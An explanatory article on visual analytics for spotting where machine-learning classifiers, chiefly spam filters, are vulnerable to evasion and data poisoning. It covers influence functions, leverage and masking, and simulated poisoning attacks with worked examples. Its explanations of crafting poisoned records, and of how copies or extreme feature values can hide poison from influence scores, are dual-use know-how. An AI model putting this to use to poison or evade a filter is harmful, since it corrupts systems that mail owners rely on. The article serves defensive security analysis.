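# Visual analytics of how training records and features expose a model to adversarial manipulation

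## What an adversary can change and what an analyst can see

Visual analytics combines computation with interactive graphics so that people can explore data and the models built from it. Machine-learning developers use it to see how a model behaves and decide what to change. Security analysts can use it to find where an adversary could manipulate a model. A model's output depends on its training examples and the attributes that describe them, so anyone who can alter either may be able to alter the output. Visual tools for this task compute how sensitive the model is to particular examples and attributes, and display the results in a searchable form.

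Spam filtering is one of the oldest settings for such attacks. In its standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004, when researchers showed that altered messages could get past them, and to 2008, when another group corrupted a filter's training data.

### How a spam filter works

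A spam filter is a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate mail. Its developers start from a training set of past emails. Each email is one training record and carries a label, the class that a person or another system gave it. Software turns each email into a row of numbers for the classifier to use. These numbers are the email's features, such as the percentage of its words that are "free". In *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2019) built their test filter from 400 emails with 57 features each, mostly word frequencies.

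Training sets the model's parameters so that its predictions match the labels as well as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the parameters are one weight per feature and a constant. Suppose a filter has only two features, the percentage of words that are "free" (F) and the percentage that are "meeting" (M), and training produces this rule:

score = 2F − M − 1

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of spam. The filter junks any email whose probability is above one half, which means its score is positive. An email with F = 1 and M = 0 scores 1 and gets a spam probability of 0.73. The decision boundary is the set of points where the prediction switches from one class to the other. Here it is the straight line 2F − M = 1, while more flexible models have curved boundaries.

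If each email is a point whose coordinates are its features, its neighbours are the records closest to it. Records are close when their feature values are similar, even if their meanings differ, so a bank's warning about fraud may be a near neighbour of a fraudulent email that shares its vocabulary. Feature importance measures how much a feature counts in the model's predictions. In logistic regression, analysts often judge it by the size of the weights, so "free" counts for more than "meeting" in the rule above, though the comparison is fair only when both features use the same scale. Tree-based models need other measures.

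A spam filter becomes less effective as spam changes. Its owner therefore retrains it from time to time after adding recent mail, much of it written by spammers, to the training set.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

An evasion attack changes the input and leaves the model alone. A spammer whose email scored 1 can rework it so that M rises to 2 while F stays at 1. The score falls to −1 and the spam probability to 0.27, so the email crosses the boundary and reaches the inbox. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds, alters or relabels training records so that retraining moves the boundary past an unchanged email.

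*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a company wants to stop a competitor's promotions from reaching a customer. It floods the customer with spam that contains the competitor's name. When the spam filter is next trained, it learns to associate the name with spam, and it then sends the competitor's genuine emails to the junk folder. The planted emails really are spam, so someone checking their labels would find no errors.

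Ma and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, and NIST uses nearly the same dimensions. In a reliability attack, the attacker wants the filter to fail in general. The designers of the 2008 attack did this by filling "spam" with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the retrained filter began to junk genuine messages. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change one or a few predictions and leave the rest as they were. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as an odd phrase, in the training data so that any later message with the phrase gets the class the attacker chose. The attacker must be able to influence both the training data and the later inputs.

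Attacks with these goals change the boundary in different ways. In Cina and colleagues' illustration, flipping labels in the training set skews the whole boundary and raises errors on future inputs generally. A targeted attack leaves nearly all records on the correct side and creates a small region of misclassification around the one record the attacker is targeting.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data, the type of model and its settings, to black-box, where they can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption, but analysts make it because it gives them the worst case. Keeping a filter secret also protects it less than its owner might hope, because an attacker can collect similar emails, train a substitute filter and design the poison against that. Cina and colleagues cite work in which poison made this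 way was effective against the real target.

An attacker's capability depends on which data they can change and how. A spammer can usually insert records, because the filter's owner collects the spammer's mail along with everyone else's, but the spammer cannot edit emails that other people sent. Controlling labels is a separate capability, and attackers without it must craft records that do damage under labels someone else assigns.

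The strategy is the attacker's plan for getting the most effect with the least effort. In a targeted attack by insertion, the attacker starts with a training set D and a target record t, the email whose prediction they want to change. They look for the smallest set of inserted records P such that a model trained on D and P together puts t in the other class. The budget B is the most records they may insert. Inserting 20 emails into a training set of 400 is a poisoning rate of 5 percent. The model before the attack is the victim model, and retraining on D and P produces the poisoned model. Finding the true minimum is rarely practical because the model must be retrained for every candidate P. Attack algorithms therefore take shortcuts, and the number of insertions an analyst sees on screen depends on the shortcut used.

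### Why accuracy hides a targeted attack

Before deployment, the owner of a filter normally measures its accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, on emails not used in training. If the filter classifies 360 of 400 test emails correctly, its accuracy is 90 percent. A targeted attack that makes it misclassify one of those 360 lowers accuracy to 89.75 percent, a change that retraining on new mail could easily cause. If the target is not among the test emails, accuracy may not change at all. In a test by Ma and colleagues on handwritten digits, an attack flipped the prediction for one chosen image and left the performance measures almost unchanged.

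Reliability attacks are easier to notice than targeted attacks. NIST observes that standard metrics usually reveal them because they degrade predictions overall. Averages are unsuitable for detecting a targeted attack, so the analyst has to examine individual records.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question "Where is this filter vulnerable?" can mean at least three things: which records an attacker can flip with little effort, which training records change the model most when somebody alters or removes them, and which features account for the change. A tool that helps answer one of these questions may not help with the others.

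Finding inputs whose predictions are easy to reverse is different from finding influential training records. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest set of training records whose removal would reverse a given prediction. One test review praised a film for rising above a plot of sex, drugs and show tunes, but the model classed it as negative. Removing a single training review, a hostile one about a film that mixed sex, psychology, drugs and philosophy, would have reversed that prediction. The hostile review would therefore appear in a list of the training records with most effect on the prediction. The favourable review would not, because it was never in the training set, even though its prediction is easy to reverse.

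Having to remove only one record is an extreme case. With simple word-count features, the sets that Yang and colleagues found for film reviews averaged 151 records, and for some reviews they found no set. They also found high-confidence predictions that removing a small set of records would overturn, so an analyst cannot identify the easily overturned predictions just by looking for unsure ones. Their count covers only removals, so it doesn't measure how many emails a spammer would have to insert. A record whose prediction is easy to overturn by removal may be hard to overturn by insertion, or vice versa.

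The words "sex" and "drugs" appear in both reviews and are the obvious candidates for the features behind the prediction, but that is a guess from reading the text. To test it, an analyst would have to change those features and see whether the prediction changes. Yang and colleagues point to related work that does this systematically by searching for the smallest set of features that flips a prediction when replaced with uninformative values.

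The meaning of "carrying the change" also depends on the attack. In evasion, the features of interest are those the attacker edits in the message, while in poisoning they are those whose role in the model shifts after retraining. A ranking of features by importance in the victim model can miss the second kind. In the story of the competing companies, the competitor's name may have had a weight close to zero before the attack, which would put it near the bottom of the ranking even though the attacker used it.

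### Measures and linked views

Visual analytics tries to show these answers side by side. It computes how far each record lies from the decision boundary, how many insertions a given attack needs to flip the record's classification, how much a prediction would change without a certain training record (which influence functions estimate without retraining), and how important each feature is before and after an attack. It also displays the same data in several views, commonly a sortable table of records, a scatterplot that places similar records near each other, a list of features with their distributions, and a network that joins each record to its neighbours.

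The views are linked, so selecting a record in one highlights it in the others. For example, when an analyst clicks the table row for the supplier's promotion that went to junk, the scatterplot highlights its point in the middle of a cluster of spam. The neighbour network shows that the closest records are all recent arrivals from unknown senders, and the supplier's name has jumped to near the top of the feature list. The table alone would have shown only a wrong prediction and a probability. The scatterplot can mislead, though, because it projects 57 dimensions onto two, and points that touch on the screen may be far apart in the data.

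Most visual tools for machine learning allow this sort of selection. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) examined 184 papers on such tools from ten years of IEEE VIS, the main conference for visualisation research. They found that 90.2 percent of the systems let users select or focus on items. Fewer papers, 60.3 percent, reported a concrete action that a user took through the system, such as editing data or adjusting a model, and 15.2 percent reported no action. They also found that the tools concentrate on evaluating finished models and give less support to preparing data. This gap matters for poisoning because the poisoned data enters during preparation.

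### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether these measures and views work, and each supports different conclusions. Theoretical analysis can determine exactly how much one record or feature value changes a model, but only if the model meets the theory's assumptions, which many neural networks do not. A successful simulated attack proves that a record is exploitable and shows how much manipulation is enough to exploit it. If the attack fails, a different algorithm might still succeed.

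Case reports and interviews show that a skilled person can reach a plausible explanation with a tool, but not that the explanation is right or that the person needed the tool. User studies that measure performance can establish whether people do better with the tool, at least on the tasks the researchers set, but such studies are scarce. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) reviewed 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning in general. All 52 offered a case study, 8 measured how well users performed, and over 60 percent gave no concrete evidence that the tool had affected the machine-learning pipeline.

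Researchers can test a sensitivity measure directly by changing the records, retraining the model and comparing the result with the measure's prediction. A measure that passes may still fail to distinguish a malicious record from a legitimate one that strongly affects the model. In planted-poison experiments, researchers know which records are bad and can count how many a method finds, but they chose the attack themselves, and a real attacker may choose another. Some researchers deliberately try to make the scores or pictures misleading. Their successes show that a tool can fail, but usually not how often it fails when nobody is trying to fool it.

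## Theory: how far one record or feature value can move a model

The most direct way to measure a training record's effect on a model is to delete the record, retrain, and compare the two models. The difference is called the record's leave-one-out effect. It can be measured in the model's parameters, in one prediction, or in the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to minimize.

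Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying a feature x by a slope θ, and the training set has three records, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 2). Least-squares training minimizes the sum of squared errors by setting θ to the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 15/30, or 0.5. The first two records lie on a line of slope 1, so deleting the third and retraining raises θ to 1.0, a leave-one-out effect of +0.5. Deleting only the second record gives 11/26, or 0.423, an effect of −0.077, and deleting only the first has an effect of −0.017.

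A single record can move a least-squares model by any amount. If the third record's label were −100 instead of 2, the slope would be −16.5, and a more extreme label would push it further. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), describes least squares as completely non-robust for this reason. It adds that a method that minimises the median squared error instead of the mean can withstand corruption of up to half the records. An attacker cannot give a classifier a label of −100, but may still be able to choose extreme feature values.

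Retraining three times is easy here, but a set of 400 emails needs 400 retrainings, and retraining a large neural network once per record is infeasible. Some visual tools still retrain the model for a handful of records. Ma and colleagues, for example, display a relative impact, which is a leave-one-out effect computed for a target record's neighbours.

### Reweighting a record instead of deleting it

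Influence functions estimate how deleting one training record would change a model's parameters, without retraining the model. They measure how fast the trained parameters change when the record's weight changes slightly, then extrapolate to full deletion. The method comes from regression diagnostics, the branch of statistics that checks how much a fitted model depends on single observations. Cook and Weisberg set it out in 1982, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning.

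Let L(z, θ) be the loss of the model with parameters θ on record z. In the example, it is half the squared error, ½(y − θx)². The factor of ½ only simplifies the algebra. Let R(θ) be the average loss over all n training records, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise R(θ).

1. Give record z a small extra weight ε. The new parameters θ(ε) minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ). When ε is 0, this is the original model. When ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels the record's share of the average, which deletes it.

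2. At a minimum the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes in each parameter, is zero: ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The result is H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes how sharply the average loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from θ̂.

4. Solve for the rate of change, which is the influence function: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

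5. Multiply by −1/n to estimate the effect of deletion: change in θ ≈ (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The estimate is large when the record's loss is steep at the trained parameters and the average loss is flat in that direction. For the third record, the model predicts 2.5 and the label is 2, so the gradient is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 10. The estimated change in slope is therefore 2.5/10 divided by 3, or 0.083. The estimate has the right sign, but the true change is six times as large.

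An attacker usually cares about one target record more than about the parameters. The chain rule carries the estimate over to the loss on a target t:

change in L(t) ≈ (1/n)·∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

For the target (4, 4), the model predicts 2, so the loss is 2 and its gradient is −8. Multiplying −8 by 0.083 gives an estimated change of −0.67 in the loss from deleting the third record. The loss actually falls by 2, to zero. The estimate is too small by a factor of three, rather than six, because it also treats the target's loss as linear in θ, and this second approximation errs in the opposite direction.

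A negative number in this formula means that deleting the record would lower the target's loss, so the record harms that prediction. Many papers instead report the effect of adding weight to the record, which reverses the sign. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a review of the method, treats a positive score as harmful. Anyone sorting a table by influence score needs to know which convention the tool follows.

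The formula also lets a tool score many records with little computation. The slow part, multiplying H⁻¹ by the target's gradient, is the same for every training record. Koh and Liang compute it once and then need only one dot product per record, so a tool can fill a column of scores for a chosen target.

In logistic regression, the size of the score is the product of three quantities: the probability the model gives to the wrong class for the training record, the same probability for the target, and how closely their features align after H⁻¹ has adjusted for the rest of the data. For example, the two-word spam rule gave one email a spam probability of 0.73. As a training record, that email contributes a factor of 0.27 if it is labelled "spam" and 0.73 if it is labelled "legitimate", which makes its influence 2.7 times as large. Mislabelled records therefore tend to score high. Because of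 the third quantity, influential records need not be near neighbours of the target. In a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found that many training images that harmed the prediction for a 7 were correctly labelled 7s.

A record's score also depends on the output used to measure its effect. In *DIVINE*, Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021) built a logistic regression on five records, one of them an outlier, then planted a sixth that the model misclassified and that made it less accurate for one group than for another. The harmless outlier ranked first when they scored records by their effect on total loss, but the planted record ranked first when they scored by the accuracy gap between the groups.

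### When the derivation holds

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex and that training has reached the minimum. Smoothness guarantees that H exists. Support vector machines, a type of classifier, break this assumption because their loss has a kink, and the second derivative doesn't show how close a record is to the kink. Koh and Liang overestimated the influence of records on such a model until they replaced the kink with a smooth curve.

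A strictly convex loss is bowl-shaped and has a single minimum, which determines the model that retraining would produce. Neural network losses are not strictly convex. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) proves that part of the result holds under a weaker condition, that the trained parameters are a stationary point of the loss and H is invertible there. A small reweighting then creates a new stationary point nearby, and the formula gives the rate at which it moves. But retraining from scratch is not guaranteed to reach that point.

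H is hard to invert in large networks, where much of the curvature is close to zero and some is negative. In one of Schioppa and colleagues' image models, the most negative curvature was about −5. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, adds some positive curvature, but in that model it was on the order of 0.0001, too small to offset the negative curvature. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H or of an approximation to it. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend the Gauss–Newton approximation, which is always invertible once damped. The user has to choose the constant, and the scores depend on it.

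The third assumption enters at step 2, which sets the gradient to zero, but developers often stop training a network before the gradient reaches zero. Schioppa and colleagues also identify a problem that remains even after the other assumptions are repaired. Two training runs that differ by a small reweighting can drift apart as training continues, until a straight-line estimate no longer describes the difference. Checking how accurate the scores are for a deep network therefore requires retraining it.

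### Leverage

The sixfold error in the example occurs because the formula uses the curvature from all three records, including the one being removed. None of the failures above explains it, because the loss is smooth and convex and the slope is exactly optimal. Using sums instead of averages, the influence estimate is 2.5/30, where 30 is the sum of x² over all three records. The third record contributes 25 of those 30 units, so removing it leaves 5, and the exact effect is 2.5/5.

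The share is called leverage, here 25/30 or 0.83. In linear regression it links the two quantities exactly, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, point out:

true effect of deletion = influence estimate / (1 − leverage)

Dividing 0.083 by 1 − 25/30 gives 0.5. The influence function's estimate is wrong because it uses the rate of change at full weight, while most of the change in slope happens as the record's weight nears zero. The slope is 0.571 at half weight, 0.8 at a tenth, and 1.0 at zero.

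The second record has a leverage of only 4/30, and its estimated influence, 0.067 in magnitude, is close to the true 0.077. The influence scores make the third record look 1.25 times as important as the second, when it is actually 6.5 times as important. An analyst reading the scores would rank the right record first but would not see how much more important it is.

The scores can also rank records in the wrong order. Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression the record with the highest score may not be the one whose deletion has the most effect. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, generated 1,000 records along a line of slope −1 and added one at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted slope was close to +1 with that record and close to −1 without it, but the influence method ranked one of the original 1,000 records as the most influential.

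The reason is that the score multiplies a leverage-like term by the residual, the gap between label and prediction. A very distant record pulls the line so close to itself that its residual becomes very small. Moving the third record of the worked example from (5, 2) to (50, 20) also lowers its score, to 0.0012, while raising the true effect of deleting it to 0.6. An attacker who can choose feature values freely can therefore increase a record's effect on the model while lowering its score.

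For insertion, the formula with its sign reversed overestimates the change instead. It predicts that adding a second copy of (5, 2) would lower the slope by 0.083, but the true fall is 0.045 because the new record also adds curvature, which makes the divisor 1 + leverage. Someone using influence scores to estimate how much a spammer could change such a model by inserting emails would therefore overestimate the effect of each email.

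Leverage matters more as models gain parameters. In linear regression without regularisation, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of records. With 400 emails, 57 features and a constant, the average is 0.145, and a typical influence score is about 15 percent too small. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses a spam collection of 4,137 emails and 3,294 word features. The same calculation there gives an average of 0.8, and a typical score is too small by a factor of about five. Regularisation reduces both the leverage and the error.

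Rubinstein and Hopkins propose dividing each record's influence score by 1 minus its generalised leverage, which takes little extra computation for logistic regression. Their analysis also explains why raw influence scores often rank records well even when they are too small. If all records have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by about the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. That condition may fail when poisoned records have unusual features. Rubinstein and Hopkins present the rescaled score as a better estimate, but do not expect it to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

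### From whole records to single feature values

An attacker may be able to edit a record without deleting it, and an analyst may want to know which of its values matters. Koh and Liang extend the derivation to cover this. They treat an edit as a swap, in which the original record loses a little weight and an edited version gains the same amount. For a small edit δ to the features, this gives:

change in θ ≈ −(1/n)H⁻¹[∇ₓ∇θL(z, θ̂)]δ

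The term in brackets describes how the record's gradient changes with each of its feature values. This gives a separate sensitivity for every feature of every training record, and the chain rule converts each sensitivity into an effect on a target's loss, as before. The same calculation applies to labels.

| Record | Leverage | Estimated effect of deletion on slope | True effect of deletion | Effect per unit of label | Effect per unit of feature |
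|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.03 | −0.017 | −0.017 | 0.033 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0.13 | −0.067 | −0.077 | 0.067 | 0 |
| (5, 2) | 0.83 | +0.083 | +0.500 | 0.167 | −0.100 |

For the third record, the slope rises by 0.167 for each unit added to its label and falls by about 0.1 for each unit added to its feature. The label rate is exact for a change of any size, because relabelling does not change the curvature. Raising the label from 2 to 5 raises the slope by 0.5, to 1.0, which is the same result as deleting the record. The feature rate is accurate only for small edits. Lowering the feature from 5 to 4 raises the slope by 0.119 rather than the predicted 0.1, and lowering it to 2 raises the slope by 0.5 rather than 0.3.

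Unlike feature importance, influence is measured for individual training records. Koh and Liang show the difference with a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed all but four of the children from the training set. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The weight on the feature marking a patient as a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. For one misjudged child, however, the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next records. The sensitivities of those four records showed that the child marker accounted for much of this influence.

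An attacker can use the same derivative to decide which values to edit and in which direction. Koh and Liang used it to alter training images, and they suggest that developers use its size to measure how vulnerable a model is. Computing the derivative requires white-box knowledge.

### Masking: why copies hide one another

If the attacker inserts a second copy of (5, 2), the slope falls from 0.5 to 25/55, or 0.455. Deleting one copy brings it back to 0.5, a change of only 0.045, because the other copy still keeps the slope low. Deleting both raises the slope to 1.0, a change of 0.545, which is 12 times the effect of deleting either copy alone. This effect is called masking, and Huang and colleagues trace it to work on outliers in the 1980s.

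The figure of 0.045 is already the exact leave-one-out effect, so correcting for leverage does not solve the problem. According to Hu and colleagues, deleting all c identical copies of a record, each with leverage h, has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one. With two copies, each with a leverage of 25/55, the ratio is 12. It grows without limit as the copies' combined leverage approaches 1.

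Copies also change the ranking. With two copies, each has an influence score of magnitude 0.025, below the 0.040 of the innocent record (2, 2). With three, even the exact leave-one-out effects are in the wrong order, since deleting one copy changes the slope by 0.017 and deleting (2, 2) changes it by 0.030. Deleting all three copies changes it by 0.563. The third copy barely moves the slope, from 0.455 to 0.438, so it mostly helps the attacker hide the copies. An analyst who sorts by magnitude alone would start with the wrong record, but one who already suspects that the slope is too low can look only at the records that hold it down, which are all copies.

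Poisoned records often mask one another. If a spammer sends 20 nearly identical emails, retraining without any one of them leaves the other 19 in place. Records don't have to be identical for this to happen. Huang and colleagues prove that as two similar outliers move further from the rest of the data, the sum of their separate effects can shrink to zero while their joint effect does not. Testing every group is impossible, since 400 emails contain more than 10³³ different sets of 20.

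A less computationally demanding approach is to delete the record with the largest effect, refit the model, recompute all the effects and repeat. Once one copy is gone, the remaining copies mask each other's effects less. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, 10 clustered outliers among 1,010 records changed a slope from −0.99 to +0.52. Adding up separate effects, whether estimated or exact, selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary records and missed the reversal. Deleting one record at a time found exactly the 10 outliers. With exact effects, the stepwise method worked on every realistic dataset Huang and colleagues tried, but they did construct artificial datasets on which it fails, and an attacker may be able to do the same.

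Copies that the scores miss because they are so similar can still be visible in a plot. A group of near-identical emails forms a tight cluster in a neighbour network, and an analyst can delete the whole group and retrain once. In a scatterplot, however, exact copies overlap and look like a single point unless the tool shows how many records are there. Legitimate newsletters also form clusters, so a cluster is only a candidate for this test.

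### Scores that follow training or average over subsets

Some methods avoid the leave-one-out question altogether. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, measures how much a training record changed the target's loss each time the training process used it. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each against the gradient of one or a few records. For a step of size η, the fall in the target's loss is roughly η multiplied by the dot product of the two records' gradients. TracIn adds up these products:

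TracIn(z, t) = sum over the steps that used z of η·∇L(z, θ)·∇L(t, θ)

A positive total means that the record helped to reduce the target's loss. The method needs no Hessian, convexity or optimum. In the regression example, suppose training starts at slope 0 with η = 0.01 and the target is again (4, 4). A step on the third record moves the slope to 0.1 and cuts the target's loss from 8 to 6.48, which adds 1.6 to the record's TracIn total. Once the slope has reached 0.5, a step on the same record lowers it to 0.475 and raises the loss from 2 to about 2.2, which adds −0.2. The record's total therefore depends on how long training runs, because the record helps early in training and harms later. Under a leave-one-out score, which compares only finished models, the record counts as harmful.

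Garima and colleagues argue that TracIn suits data with copies, where deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together matter. TracIn credits each copy for the training steps that used it. But Schioppa and colleagues show that changing one step also alters the steps after it, and that TracIn's formula has no term for this. In practice nobody stores every step, so the usual version adds up the products at a few saved checkpoints and assumes that training used each record once between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this may reduce accuracy.

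Shapley-style scores come from game theory, where they divide a team's reward among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply them to training records. A record's score is the average improvement in model performance when it is added to a subset of the other records, with equal total weight for each subset size. They show that, up to a constant factor, only this average meets three conditions: a record that never changes performance gets a score of zero, two records that always contribute equally get the same score, and the score for a sum of performance measures is the sum of the scores for each measure. The definition treats training as a black box, so it needs no gradients, but it needs a performance measure and a performance value for the model trained on no data. Computing the score exactly requires training a model on every subset, and the number of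 subsets doubles with each extra record. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the average by adding records in random orders and stopping once further additions make little difference.

Averaging over subsets reduces masking. With two copies of (5, 2), leave-one-out measures only the last step, from 0.5 to 0.455. The Shapley average also includes the case in which one copy joins the two clean records alone and lowers the slope from 1.0 to 0.5. But it includes the empty subset too. If the untrained model has slope 0 and performance is the negative of the loss on (4, 4), adding a copy to the empty subset improves performance. Each copy then scores +0.58 overall, although deleting both would bring the loss to zero. The clean records score 2.09 and 2.36. An analyst who looked only for negative scores would therefore miss both copies, but would reach them first by inspecting records from the lowest score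 upwards, as Ghorbani and Zou do when they search for mislabelled data.

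## Simulated attacks: which records are cheapest to exploit

Influence scores rank training records by their effect on a model, but an analyst also needs to know how many emails a spammer must send to get one message through. Ma and colleagues' tool finds this number by simulating the attack. It targets each training record in turn, inserts poisoned records into a copy of the training set, and counts how many it takes for the retrained model to put the target in the other class. It uses two attack algorithms, Binary-Search and StingRay, which both assume that the attacker has white-box knowledge and can insert records but not edit existing ones.

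### How the two attacks work

Both algorithms follow the same loop:

1. Find a record near the target that belongs to the desired class, the one the attacker wants the target to end up in.
2. Use that neighbour to craft a candidate record, and give it the label of the desired class.
3. Add the candidate to the training set and retrain the model.
4. Stop if the target's prediction has flipped or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

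They differ in step 2. Binary-Search comes from *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams* (2017), in which Burkard and Lagesse attacked a support vector machine that keeps learning from new data. It places the candidate at the midpoint between the target and the neighbour. If that point falls outside the desired class, the algorithm moves the candidate halfway back towards the neighbour and tries again.

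StingRay copies the neighbour and changes some of the copy's features. Ma and colleagues' version uses a feature importance measure to select the less informative features, changes their values at random, and inserts the copy that lands closest to the target. The original version, in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), gives each copy some of the target's own features. For example, to get a malicious Android app past a detector, it adds some of the app's permissions and system calls to harmless apps. The original also discards any crafted record that does much damage by itself, a precaution that Ma and colleagues do not describe. Success rates for one version therefore may not hold for the other.

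A spam filter might use one feature, the percentage of an email's words that are "free". Its training set has legitimate emails at 0, 1 and 2 and spam emails at 6, 9 and 12. The filter assigns an email to the class with the closer average. The averages are 1 and 9, so the boundary is at 5. The attack targets the spam email at 6.

The nearest legitimate email is at 2, so Binary-Search inserts an email at 4 and labels it "legitimate". The legitimate average rises to 1.75 and the boundary moves to 5.38. The next midpoint, between 4 and 6, is 5. StingRay has only one feature to change. Suppose its best random change puts each copy 0.5 closer to the target than the record it copied.

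| Insertion | Binary-Search inserts at | Boundary moves to | StingRay inserts at | Boundary moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.38 | 2.5 | 5.19 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.70 | 3 | 5.35 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.96 | 3.5 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 6.16 (flip) | 4 | 5.64 |
| 5 | | | 4.5 | 5.78 |
| 6 | | | 5 | 5.92 |
| 7 | | | 5.5 | 6.05 (flip) |

Binary-Search needs four insertions and StingRay needs seven, but an attacker who placed emails just below the boundary, at 4.9, 5.4 and 5.8, would need only three. An attacker who controlled the labels could succeed with a single email at 10, labeled legitimate. Binary-Search never succeeds against the spam at 9, because the boundary lies midway between the legitimate average and 9, and inserting emails below the boundary cannot push it past 9.

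The count also depends on the target being a training record. The spam at 6 stays in the training set with its correct label, which keeps the boundary lower. If it were a new email, the boundary would start at 5.75, and one insertion at 4 would move it to 6.13, past the email. Spammers mostly care about emails they have not sent yet, so a count made on training records may overstate how many insertions they need.

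### Distance to the decision boundary

Ma and colleagues also compute each record's decision boundary distance (DBD), the shortest distance the record must move before the model changes its predicted class. They treat DBD as a sign of how hard the attack will be, because both algorithms build a chain of records from the desired class to the target.

To estimate the DBD, the tool picks random directions around the record and moves a copy along each one in fixed steps until the prediction flips. It then multiplies the smallest number of steps by the step length. If the step is 0.1 and the prediction flips after 7, 3 and 5 steps in three directions, the estimate is 0.3. The method needs only the model's predictions, so it works on any classifier.

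For a linear model with weights w and constant b, there is an exact formula:

DBD = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With the spam rule 2F − M − 1, an email with F = 1 and M = 0 has a score of 1, and its DBD is 1/√5, or 0.447. The shortest path to the boundary lowers F by 0.4 and raises M by 0.2. Changing F alone would require lowering it by 0.5, and changing M alone would require raising it by 1.

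Sampling can find the shortest route only by luck. Half of all directions lead away from a straight boundary and never meet it. A direction that does meet it, at an angle φ to the shortest route, does so at a distance of DBD/cos φ. In two dimensions, a few dozen random directions will probably include one with a small φ. In d dimensions, cos φ is typically about 1/√d in size. Ma and colleagues' images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so a random direction that meets the boundary typically does so at about √784, or 28, times the shortest distance.

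Taking the smallest distance across more directions improves the estimate, but slowly. With 1,000 directions, the smallest distance is still about nine times the true distance for the digits and about 2.5 times for emails with 57 features. To get within twice the true distance for a digit, the tool would need on the order of 10⁵⁰ directions.

The estimates can still rank records roughly correctly. On a linear model, sampling overestimates every distance by a similar factor, so mainly records with nearly equal distances swap ranks. But comparing estimated DBDs between models with different numbers of features is unreliable. Ma and colleagues used logistic regression in both case studies, so they could have used the exact formula there.

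Even an exact DBD describes evasion better than poisoning, because it measures how far the record must move to cross a fixed boundary. Suppose the one-feature filter had 30 legitimate emails instead of three, with an average of 1. The target would still be 1 away from the boundary, but the attacker would need to insert at least 21 emails, because the legitimate average has to rise above 3 and every inserted email must lie below 6.

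### Counting insertions and colouring the count

The minimum cost for a successful attack (MCSA) is the number of insertions a given algorithm needs to flip a record when there is no limit on insertions. Despite its name, it is an upper limit on the true minimum.

The tool lists the training records in a table, with columns for the true and predicted labels, the DBD and the MCSA under each algorithm. An analyst can sort by any column and click a row to open the results of an attack on that record. Coloured bars show the MCSA as a poisoning rate. Red means under 5 percent, which Ma and colleagues call high risk because so few insertions are enough, and yellow means 5 to 20 percent. Green means more than 20 percent, which they consider likely infeasible because the attacker would probably be caught. In a training set of 400 records, these limits are 20 and 80 insertions.

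The colours do not always separate records. In the digit case study, the record that took the most insertions to flip with StingRay needed 14, a poisoning rate of 3.5 percent, so every record was red for that attack. The analyst could still sort the records by number of insertions.

A record's colour also depends on which algorithm the analyst chose. In a training set of 100, needing seven insertions instead of four would turn a red bar yellow. The DBD depends on the units of the features. If the owner of the spam filter records F in words per thousand instead of per hundred, the rule becomes 0.2F − M − 1. Every email keeps its score, but the DBD of the example email rises from 0.447 to 0.98. Both attacks use distance to choose neighbours, so a change of units can also alter the MCSA.

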